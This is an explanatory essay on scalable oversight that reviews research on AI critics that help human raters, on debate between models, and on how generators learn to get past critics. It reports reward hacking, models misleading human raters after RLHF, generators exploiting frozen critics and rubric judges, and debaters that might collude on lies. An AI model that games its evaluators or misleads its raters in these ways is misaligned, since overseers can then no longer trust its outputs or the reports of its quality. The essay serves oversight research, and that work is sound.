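The team suspects that the critic had too little computing power. They sampled many solutions to find pairs that would challenge a person, but the critic got only one attempt at each solution. It was also an early version that did not use the beam search. Critics have become much better since then, so the result may be out of date. But the imbalance could easily return, because training a generator also involves sampling huge numbers of outputs and reinforcing those that look best.

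### When the assistant is wrong

In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing problems the critic invented. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, and the human check would then add nothing. Researchers call this over-reliance. They aim instead for human-AI complementarity, in which a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone.

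In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested an AI fact-checking assistant that split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The assistant was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people.

The assistant checked each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave the most common verdict. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, people were 71.3% accurate and the assistant was 60.5% accurate. Leaving only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

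The researchers then tested whether the assistant could help people with these difficult sentences. They split raters into ten groups of about 72 and showed nine of the groups different parts of its output. Only one version significantly improved accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It included search results and quoted evidence but no reasoning or verdict.

Raters who saw the assistant's evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the assistant was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. But when the assistant was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, despite repeated warnings that it could mislead them. Showing raters two opposing arguments side by side neither helped nor misled them. Showing them only the evidence raised accuracy to 79.3% when the assistant was right and did not reduce it when the assistant was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided).

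Whether a verdict is worth showing therefore depends on how often it is right. Suppose that with probability $p$ the assistant is right and raises the rater's accuracy by $g$ points, and that otherwise it lowers it by $l$ points. It helps on average if

$$p\,g > (1-p)\,l$$

When the assistant is right 60.5% of the time, the harm cancels the benefit once $l$ is about 1.5 times $g$. At 90%, $l$ would have to be nine times $g$. These 280 sentences were an unusually hard test because the researchers chose ones on which the assistant had low confidence. They are also the cases where a human rater can contribute most.

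Showing evidence stopped helping once raters had more practice. Their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% when Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment. In the repeat, seeing the full output with a verdict and confidence score made them significantly less accurate. A developer who tests a critic only once, on new raters, could therefore overestimate how much it will help later.

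Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked for similar gains on nine datasets, including science questions, long documents and deception detection. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, and people answered 49.9% correctly. Sending people the questions the AI was least certain about raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, too little for a study of this size to detect reliably. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect way of choosing between their answers would have reached only about 78%.

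Xu and colleagues also tested questions where the AI was unsure, showing people its two most likely answers with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but mostly because they adopted correct suggestions. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. People also tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was correct. The participants were all lay people, and experts might be better at rejecting wrong suggestions.

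Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews drew expert developers' attention to particular parts of the code. The developers found more low-severity problems but not more high-severity ones, and they saved no time.

Neither Jain and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested a critic in the narrow sense, since their assistants proposed answers as well as pointing out faults. A criticism lies somewhere between evidence and a verdict. A rater can test "this function accepts /safedir_private/keys.txt" but must take "this function is insecure" mostly on trust. The fact-checking results suggest that testable criticisms will mislead people less, though these studies did not compare the two kinds directly.

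A tool can also help people search for flaws and leave the judging to them. *ExCritique* (2026) presents an interactive visual tool for checking large numbers of AI-written explanations. In a controlled study, participants found more problematic examples with it than with a simpler tool.

### When the critic reports nothing

A rater can also rely too much on a critic that misses a flaw. If the critique looks thorough, the rater may check only the problems it lists. The experiments above did not isolate this effect, because the critic in the summarisation study always wrote something and the reviewers of "flawless" answers saw only those that CriticGPT had flagged.

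The summaries provide some indirect evidence. Contractors with help from the critic made about 50% more criticisms than those without. They adopted about as many criticisms from the critic as unaided contractors wrote in total, so they wrote only about half as many of their own. They may have searched less, or the critic may have already pointed out flaws they would have found themselves.

The distinction matters because an average improvement can hide a loss. Let $c$ be the probability that the critic reports a flaw and the rater accepts the report, and $u$ the probability that the rater otherwise finds the flaw alone. The total chance of finding it is

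$$c + (1-c)\,u$$

For the intended flaws in misleading summaries, this total was 45%. If contractors searched as well as they did without help, $u$ was 27% and $c$ was about 25%. If they searched only half as well, $u$ was 13.5% and $c$ was about 36%. The experiment's results fit both cases, but in the second, a contractor with the critic would be half as likely as one without it to notice a kind of flaw that the critic never reports.

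Xu and colleagues found an extreme version of this problem. In one of their methods, the AI broke each question into smaller ones, answered the easy ones itself and passed the rest to people. For conversations that might involve deception, its questions were about the surface content, such as the gardening advice one party gave, and never about whether that party was behaving suspiciously. The method did not improve results on any of the three deception datasets.

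A shared critic can also cause raters to make the same mistakes. Developers often collect several ratings per output because individual errors tend to cancel out, but they cancel out only if raters make different errors. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a study in which four people rated one conference paper using the same AI-written report. They gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With such a small sample, the narrower spread may be chance, but it is what one would expect if the report had anchored their judgement.

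Assistance doesn't always have this effect. In a larger run of the fact-checking experiment, where everyone saw the same quoted evidence, individuals were right on 75.1% of the difficult sentences and majority votes on 84.5%, so people's errors differed enough for voting to help. Showing everyone the same verdict might reduce that benefit. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) calls for studies of how AI assistance affects the diversity of reviewers' opinions and whether reviewers catch the AI's errors or pass them on.

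### The comparison nobody made in 2022 or 2024

Neither OpenAI team tested whether critic-assisted ratings produce a better generator, which Saunders and colleagues left as a next step. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had begun work on bringing models like CriticGPT into its labelling process, but its announcement gives no results for generators trained that way. Shao and colleagues trained a generator on a critic's scores with no human rater in between, so their system doesn't test whether helping people rate outputs leads to better training.

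In their 2022 paper, Saunders and colleagues used a critic to select outputs instead of training a generator. They sampled several summaries, had the critic criticise each one and kept the summary whose criticism people judged least damaging. Choosing from four summaries gave better results than choosing from two. Choosing from eight may have been worse than choosing from four, although the results were noisy. If that decline was real, stronger selection had started to favour summaries for reasons other than quality. However, they measured quality by people's own rankings, and the main experiment had shown how many flaws people miss.

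A simple calculation shows why better ratings might not lead to a better generator. Suppose two outputs are equally good except that one has a flaw. A rater who notices the flaw picks the other output, and a rater who doesn't picks at random. If raters notice the flaw with probability $d$, the clean output wins $(1+d)/2$ of comparisons, and the reward model learns a gap of

$$\ln\frac{1+d}{1-d}$$

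For misleading summaries, the detection rate $d$ is 27% without the critic and the gap is 0.55. With the critic, $d$ is 45% and the gap is 0.97, so training would discourage the average flaw much more strongly. But if contractors using the critic came to search half as well on their own, $d$ for a flaw that the critic never reports would be 13.5% and the gap would be 0.27, so training would discourage that flaw half as strongly as it did without the critic. The net effect on the generator would depend on how common such flaws are and how easily the generator can shift towards producing them, and an experiment on raters alone can't measure either.

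A direct test would train two copies of one generator, one on ratings from raters who had a critic and the other on ratings from similar raters who didn't. It would then need to compare the copies using a standard that neither the raters nor the critic had influenced, such as hidden software tests or review by experts with plenty of time. It would also need to count flaws of the kinds the critic usually reports separately from flaws of the kinds it usually misses.

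## What does debate add to a single critic?

Debate lets the other side answer the critic before the judge decides. In theory, this lets a judge with limited time settle questions far too large to check directly. Results in recent studies have been more modest. Debate has made human judges more accurate but has had mixed effects on model judges, and most of the benefit seems to come from the critic's first objection.

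### Letting the other side answer

In the shortest possible debate, one model answers, another objects and a judge decides. This is the same as rating with a critic's help, and the judge must work out alone whether the objection is true.

Debate lets the generator answer overstated criticisms and lets the critic support valid ones with evidence the judge can check. CriticGPT's report on the file-path function illustrates both benefits. The generator could answer the overstated complaint about read mode by pointing the judge to the wording of the task. It might also defend the startswith() test by replying that the function first converts every path to an absolute one, so nobody can escape the directory by typing "..". The critic could then respond with /safedir_private/keys.txt, which still passes the test, and the judge would have only that one path to check.

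Irving and colleagues set out the rules of debate as a zero-sum game in 2018. Two debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, so a judge who stopped at Alice's objection would have rejected Bali for a bad reason.

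The debate stays short because it follows a single line of argument. If Alice switches her answer from Alaska to Hawaii, she loses, since Bali was enough to beat Alaska. A debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's points to win, whereas a critic's report usually lists several flaws for the rater to check one by one.

Replies can also protect a bad answer, because a generator might respond to a true objection with a plausible falsehood and leave the judge worse off than before. The proposal therefore depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They think experiments are needed to find out whether this is true in any particular setting.

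### The theoretical claim

An earlier section wrote a single round of criticism as $\exists x\, \forall y.\, H(q,x,y)$, with the algorithm $H$ as the judge. Further rounds add further quantifiers:

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

In words, there is an opening statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, there is an answer to that reply, and so on until $H$ approves. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, formulas like this cover PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues conclude that, for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge will reach the right answer if both debaters play optimally.

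One example is counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six. A lone critic could object that the total is six, but the judge would have to test all sixteen numbers to find out who was right. In a debate, Alice must state how many primes are in each half of the range, and Bob then picks the half he disputes.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | True counts | Half that Bob disputes |
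|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

Alice's two counts must add up to the total she is defending, so a false total forces her to give a false count for at least one half. After four rounds, the only question left is whether 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. Each round halves the range, so a debate about the first million numbers would take about twenty rounds. If Alice had said six at the start, she could have answered every challenge truthfully, and Bob could not have won.

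This result assumes, among other things, that both debaters play well. Bob wins only if he knows at every step which half is wrong. If Alice is much more capable than he is, she may be able to tell lies that he can't refute. Training also might not produce debaters who play this well. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again.

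The judge must also decide the final point correctly. People tend to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true (belief bias), which could mislead them even when the final point is simple.

Finally, any false claim must break down into parts, at least one of which the judge can recognise as false. Counts break down this way because if the parts add up to a wrong total, at least one part must be wrong. A verdict that weighs many kinds of evidence may not, and some arguments contain an error that nobody can locate, which a later section discusses. Randomness also causes problems because if Alice is predicting the result of a long random simulation, she can choose the random outcomes so that each step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely.

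The original theory also assumed that the honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if its opponent uses exponentially many. The protocols also cover AI systems that behave randomly. This makes honest debate computationally feasible in principle, but the result is about ideal debaters.

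### What the judge cannot see

The first experiments mostly gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In Irving and colleagues' test with handwritten digits, two game-playing programs had access to the whole image, and the judge, an image classifier, received only the pixels they revealed. One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The classifier was 59.4% accurate with six randomly chosen pixels and 88.9% accurate with six chosen by the debaters. Accuracy fell to 74.4% when the program arguing for a wrong digit did not have to commit to one in advance. The debaters could not alter the pixels they revealed, so all the information the judge received was accurate.

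The first debate experiments in natural language had people debate questions about long reading passages. Parrish and colleagues (2022) tried debates of one and two turns, which did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, according to the review of this work in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). Debate did better when the debaters could quote from a passage that the judge could not read. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* found that debate in this setting beat consultancy, where nobody argues back. Khan and colleagues (2024) found a benefit with language models as debaters, and judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

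Results were mixed when nothing was hidden from the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found debate did not consistently beat asking the judge the question directly. All these experiments tested judging and left the debaters untrained, apart from Khan and colleagues' efforts to make them more persuasive. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained debaters by having a model argue against itself. Their judge became more accurate, but the debaters argued for assigned answers, so the experiment did not show whether debate teaches a generator to give better answers of its own.

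*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that some of the benefit came from finding the relevant quotation. Raters who use a critic usually have the whole program or summary at hand, so debate may add less for them. But raters in a hurry, like those in the study by Wen and colleagues, can't read a long passage carefully, and a debater who quotes the right sentence might help them almost as much as if the text were hidden.

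### What the judge already believes

People seldom come to a question with no opinion. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. In debate, two copies of GPT-4o cited sources and argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side. The study tested only how people judged the claims.

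| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about the same amount, but consultancy hurt only the mainstream one. Mainstream judges switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates. The sceptics' final accuracy was 4.7 points higher with debate than with consultancy. The paper gives p = 0.2 for that difference in the text but p < 0.01 in a caption, so it is safer to treat the difference as unproven.

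The comparison also depends heavily on how often the consultant is right. The study's detailed results imply that judges were about 84% accurate after hearing a consultant who argued for the truth and about 37% accurate after hearing one who didn't. If the consultant is right with probability $p$ and judges react in the same way, consultancy beats debate's 70% when

$$84p + 37(1-p) > 70$$

which means that $p$ must be above about 0.7. The researchers set $p$ at 0.5. Their result therefore shows that debate protects people against an adviser who is often wrong, but a developer whose model is right 90% of the time might get more accurate ratings by letting it argue alone. The trouble is that nobody can measure $p$ on the questions where people most need help.

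Carro and colleagues published a similar study in October 2026, also of judging alone. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They arranged for about half of the 507 human participants to start with a false general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.61% among people who read a debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.25% to 48.75% among those who had a consultant.

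The comparison is harder to interpret because the debate and consultancy groups started almost ten points apart in accuracy. The debate group began below 50%, so it would have improved somewhat even if everyone had guessed again. It finished about nine points above the consultancy group. Judging from the percentages, the groups had roughly 92 and 80 people, so that difference is little more than one standard error. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that debate corrects false beliefs, but only weak evidence that it leaves people more accurate than consultancy does.

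Carro and colleagues also tested whether people who had read a debate about one subtopic judged a related one better. For instance, people might read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, then answer a question about an accident in 2000. Accuracy rose from 50.56% before the debate to 58.43% after it, but the latter was not significantly above chance (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). The researchers suggest that the benefit carried over, since this group finished within a point of the main debate group. But the confidence interval for the difference between the groups is −15.0 to +13.3 points, so the benefit may have carried over fully or hardly at all.

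Combining several people's judgements helped more. When the researchers combined votes cast after the debate and weighted them by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.83% to 65.28%. Discussion among the judges added nothing to the gains from the debate.

### How strong the judge is

Model judges gained less from the same debates. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.40%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95% (p = 0.068) and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suspect that the models already knew many of the facts from their training, so the debates could add little and had many chances to mislead them.

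When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, its accuracy fell from 13.13% before the debate to 8.08% after it. The test is somewhat artificial because the prompt told the model both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change its mind if the debate gave it good reason, so its failure to update may partly reflect conflicting instructions.

The researchers also tentatively point to the gap in ability between debater and judge. A judge nearly as strong as the debaters would learn little from them, while a much weaker one couldn't follow their arguments. But people gained from debate even though they presumably knew far less than Claude Opus 4.5 about these topics, so a simple ranking by ability doesn't fully explain the results.

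*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, tests debate as a way to judge answers, with the aim of producing better reward labels. One model proposes a solution to a programming contest problem or a visual logic puzzle, another model agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker judge decides whether it is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends the answer it actually gave. No model has to defend a side chosen by coin toss, which was the problem with Rahman and colleagues' baseline.

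The study scored judges on how well they recognised both correct and incorrect answers, so a judge could not do well by approving everything. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, and made no significant difference in the other two. In the three pairings that improved, judges accepted wrong answers less often (by 7.3 to 10.0 points) and rejected right ones about as often as before. This is useful for training because approving a wrong answer teaches the generator to repeat it.

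In every successful pairing, the critic was better at recognising wrong answers than a judge who saw only the problem and the answer, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more. In one of those two, the judge had worked through the problem in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed from consultancy. With a critic present, that share fell to 16–31%, and the judge tended to summarise what the two sides had said.

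In the successful pairings, the judge's score after seeing the critic's argument was within three points of the critic's own, so a developer could have used the critic's verdicts directly and got labels of about the same quality. A separate judge is more valuable when the critic has an incentive to mislead. Training critics to win might create that incentive, but these critics had not been trained that way.

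### Whether replies help

The same experiment tested whether replies matter by removing the second round of arguments, in which the debaters could respond to each other. This made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict with and without that round on 94–99% of problems. On this evidence, a developer who wants a single label per answer can ask for only one independent criticism.

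Kenton and colleagues found some benefit from a reply when they trained models using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's verdicts replace human ratings. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class wrote solutions to mathematics problems and also acted as the critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was correct and did not change during training. If the judge sided with the generator in six out of eight votes, the generator received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

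The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress. On problems kept out of training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. A generator trained directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The debate-trained generator also kept its accuracy as training continued, while the generator trained without a critic became less accurate as it learned to exploit the judge.

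In preliminary runs with the ordinary judge, letting the generator reply to the critic brought no gain beyond that from the criticism alone. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. With this weaker judge, a single criticism helped, and adding a reply helped more. Together, they made the generator nearly as accurate as it had been with the ordinary judge and one criticism. It isn't clear why the replies helped, since they were often blustering rather than careful. Perhaps a judge that can't solve the problem alone has to rely more on what the debaters write.

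These exchanges are not much like the prime-counting game, in which a false total from Alice always leads to a false count that the judge can check. In the mathematics experiment, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a solution can contain a bad step and still end with the right number. The critic may therefore expose a bad step without showing whether the answer is right, which leaves the judge to solve the problem from scratch. None of these recent experiments ran for more than three rounds or required the debaters to narrow their dispute in each round, so they provide little evidence about whether long, structured debates could work as the theory predicts.

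### What the debaters believe

Most experiments treat a debater who defends a wrong answer as a liar, but a model may sincerely believe that answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, separated lying from sincere belief with 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. They asked four models for their views several times, in different wordings, and kept only the questions on which every model was consistent. The models then debated, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. The experiment tested persuasion rather than accuracy because the questions had no correct answers.

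Models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. The researchers take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But when another model compared pairs of arguments by the same debater, it rated those that contradicted the debater's beliefs higher in quality, especially for clarity and relevance. The sincere arguments may also have succeeded partly because the judge shared some of the debaters' opinions, since language models learn from similar text. Even if sincerity makes a model more convincing, a model that sincerely believes something false would have the same advantage.

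When the models read a description of a judge who seemed likely to disagree with them, they also tended to defend the view that the judge would prefer. A critic trained to win might similarly raise flaws that the rater already expects to find.

When debaters took turns, the judge also favoured the one who spoke second. In critic-assisted rating, the critic speaks last, so it may get a similar advantage whether or not its objection is sound. Letting the generator reply would give it that advantage instead. Simultaneous statements avoid the problem, but then neither side can answer what the other has just written.

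### Resolving a disagreement together

If a weak judge can't tell which of two experts is right, it may help to have the experts settle it between themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested this with models that start from different answers to a hard question. In each round, both models look for the crux of their disagreement, the premise or step it depends on. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or run out of rounds, and the judge reads the exchange and decides.

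On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were 62.1% accurate with this method and 49.2% accurate with standard debate, in which neither side could change its answer. The study focuses on cases where one of the two starting answers is correct, so standard debate did about as well as picking between them at random.

The gain has a simple explanation. Let $T$ be the probability that the two models end up agreeing on the right answer, $W$ the probability that they agree on a wrong one, and $q$ the judge's accuracy when they still disagree. If the judge always accepts an agreement and is equally accurate on unresolved disputes in both methods, debate gives an accuracy of $q$ and collaboration gives

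$$T + q(1 - T - W)$$

Collaboration is then better whenever $T/(T+W) > q$, that is, whenever the models are right more often when they agree than the judge would be when choosing between them. This condition is easy to meet when the judge is close to guessing, and it gets harder to meet as the judge becomes able to check more of the claims.

The method works only if the models are honestly trying to find the answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow their instructions and reason reliably, and acknowledge that a fundamentally dishonest model could defeat either method. In 2018, Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honest behaviour, but worried that the debaters could collude by telling lies that fit together. Jiang and colleagues tested judging and did not reward the models for the outcome. If both models were trained to win the judge's approval,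 they could earn it by agreeing on a convincing mistake, with no opponent to point it out.

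## How does a generator learn to get past a critic?

Training makes a generator more likely to produce whatever earned a high score. An output can escape criticism because it is sound or because the critic doesn't report its flaws, and it earns the same reward either way. A generator trained on critic-assisted ratings will tend to lose the flaws the critic catches and keep those it misses. If a missed flaw also makes outputs look better, training will make it more common. Most of the evidence for this comes from reward models, fixed rubrics and model judges, so it is only indirect evidence about critics that write feedback for human raters.

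### Selection without intent

A generator can learn to get past a critic even if it has no information about the critic. Suppose that 10 of 100 programs for the file-path task use the flawed startswith() test, and that the critic misses the flaw in nine of them. Those nine programs get full marks, so training reinforces what they have in common, including startswith(). This would happen even if the generator couldn't distinguish the flawed test from a correct one.

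Wen and colleagues call the result "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended", because developers don't mean to train a model that misleads people. They also tried to detect it with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Probing can detect models that someone has deliberately trained to mislead, but it did not work on models that ordinary RLHF had made misleading. Developers therefore can't assume that tools built to catch deliberate deception will also catch the unintended kind, though the models may still have had some internal sign of their errors.

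Saunders and colleagues gave the same mechanism as a reason to build critics. Evaluators usually miss fewer flaws with a critic's help, but training still favours outputs with the flaws they miss.

### A worked example

Suppose that 60% of a generator's outputs are sound at the start, and that four types of flaw, A, B, C and D, account for 10% each. The critic flags types A to C 90% of the time but D only 5% of the time, and it never flags a sound output. An output earns a reward of 1 if the critic flags nothing and 0 otherwise. The expected reward $R$ is then 1 for a sound output, 0.1 for types A to C and 0.95 for D. Training changes the probability of each type $x$ according to

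$$p_{\text{new}}(x) \propto p_{\text{old}}(x)\, e^{4R(x)}$$

In RLHF, developers often penalize the generator for drifting away from its original version. This formula gives the best trade-off between a high average reward and that penalty. The 4 is the strength of the training, and it would be larger with a lighter penalty.

| Type of output | Share before | Expected reward | Share before × $e^{4R}$ | Share after |
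|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60% | 1.00 | 32.76 | 86.9% |
| A, B and C together | 30% | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1.2% |
| D | 10% | 0.95 | 4.47 | 11.9% |

The critic clearly helped. Flawed outputs fell from 40% to about 13%, and types A to C almost disappeared. But type D now makes up about 91% of the flawed outputs, so the critic catches about 13% of them, down from 69%. The critic itself has not changed, but its catch rate also depends on the mix of flaws, which training changed.

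A developer who watched only the critic's reports would overestimate the generator's progress. The share of outputs that the critic flags falls from 27.5% to 1.7%, a sixteenfold drop, while the share that actually have flaws falls only threefold.

Most of this failure happens because the critic catches some types of flaw more often than others. If it caught each of the four types 69% of the time, the same training would cut flawed outputs to about 4%, and the catch rate would stay at 69%. A test that reported only the average catch rate before training could not distinguish the two critics. Saunders and colleagues similarly warn that their own measurements are especially unreliable if human raters miss flaws systematically instead of at random.

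### When the missed flaw looks better

So far, an unflagged D has earned no more than a sound output, but careless work can look better than careful work. If an unflagged D earns a reward of 1.3, its expected reward is 0.95 × 1.3, or about 1.24, and D rises from 10% to about 30% of all outputs. The critic still flags only 2.3% of outputs, so its reports look almost as reassuring as before.

The strength of the training now matters much more:

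| Strength | Sound | A to C | D | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 74% | 6% | 20% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 69% | 1% | 30% | 1.06 |
| 8 | 48% | under 0.1% | 52% | 1.12 |
| 16 | 12% | under 0.1% | 88% | 1.21 |

The average reward keeps rising, but the share of sound outputs peaks at a strength of about 2 and then falls. At first, most of the improvement comes from removing types A to C. Once those are gone, the only way to raise the reward further is to replace sound outputs with type D.

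In general, if the critic catches a flaw with probability $c$ and an unflagged output with that flaw earns $b$, the flaw gains on sound outputs whenever

$$(1-c)\,b > 1$$

With $b = 1.3$, the critic needs to catch D only about 23% of the time to remove D's advantage. A critic can therefore help a lot even if it catches a neglected type of flaw only occasionally. But if the critic raises false alarms on sound outputs more often than it flags D, D gains an advantage even when it looks no better than they do.

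### Over-optimised rewards

Researchers first measured this rise and fall with reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained against one reward model and measured the results with another, "gold" model that stood in for the true objective. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), they found that training against the learned reward beyond a certain point lowers the gold reward. Wen and colleagues later studied how this kind of training affects human raters, who accepted a model's wrong answers on programming tasks 18.3 percentage points more often after it was trained with RLHF. The increase was even larger on their reading questions.

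*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (Han, Hu and Liu, 2026) reports an extreme case with a frozen critic, which doesn't change while the generator trains against it. The generator was a small language model (105 million parameters) that refines a whole answer at once by gradually removing noise. The critic was a network that predicted from a half-finished answer the probability that the finished one would be correct. One task was to combine four numbers to make 24, which a program can check exactly.

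Before training began, the critic could pick a successful attempt from several at the same puzzle 94% of the time, compared with 55% for a random choice. Training against the critic first raised the generator's accuracy on new puzzles from 44.0% to 49.3%, but accuracy then fell to 0.5%. Between iterations 250 and 1,500, the true success rate on the training puzzles fell from 78% to 0%, while the critic's predicted log-odds of success rose from about 3 (a probability of 95%) to over 80 (virtual certainty).

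Han and colleagues found that a better frozen critic did not prevent the collapse, and that the generator exploited any frozen critic within a few hundred updates. When they refitted the critic after every update, accuracy reached 58.2% and ended at 57.5%. But when the refitted critic lacked one of its inputs, accuracy still fell from 47.0% to 12.9%.

These results probably exaggerate how quickly a critic that writes critiques would fail. Han and colleagues fed the critic's gradient directly to the generator, so each update followed the direction that would most raise the critic's prediction. A rater's score doesn't provide that direction, so a generator trained on it has to find the exploit by sampling. But the experiment is strong evidence that a critic's accuracy on the original outputs is a poor guide to how accurate it will remain once a generator is trained against it.

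A similar collapse happened when the evaluator was a language model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the evaluator answered questions about each solution, and its answers determined the reward. Accuracy improved strongly at first, then levelled off. When training continued long after that, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The generator's reasoning had become formulaic and less and less related to the problem, yet the evaluator answered "Yes" when asked about wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

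### Flaws that a rubric leaves out

The studies above show that generators exploit weak evaluators, but not which flaws the evaluators miss. Those flaws are easier to identify in work on fixed rubrics, because a rubric lists exactly what earns a reward. A language model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained models this way on medical and scientific questions. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on separate questions, using both the cheap judge from training and a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much. In medicine, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Generosity alone can't explain why the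 two judges' scores moved in opposite directions, because a judge that was merely too generous would score answers too high throughout.

The researchers suspected that the rubric was easy to exploit because it never changed. A generator can satisfy "well-organized" on every question, whatever the content, by opening with a neat bulleted summary. They therefore removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. In science, this raised the stronger judge's late score for their largest model by 6 to 7 points, but the score still fell by at least 16 points from its peak.

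*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of failure that a single score would mix together. The judge can misapply the rubric, or the rubric can leave something out. To study the judge's mistakes, the paper takes the criteria that the training judge said a generator had newly met since the last checkpoint, and measures how many of them a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

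With a weak judge, the rejected share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. A common mistake was giving credit to an answer that met only one of two joint requirements.

Using a stronger judge did not fix the rubric's flaws. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong judge against the original model. The panel's judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness.

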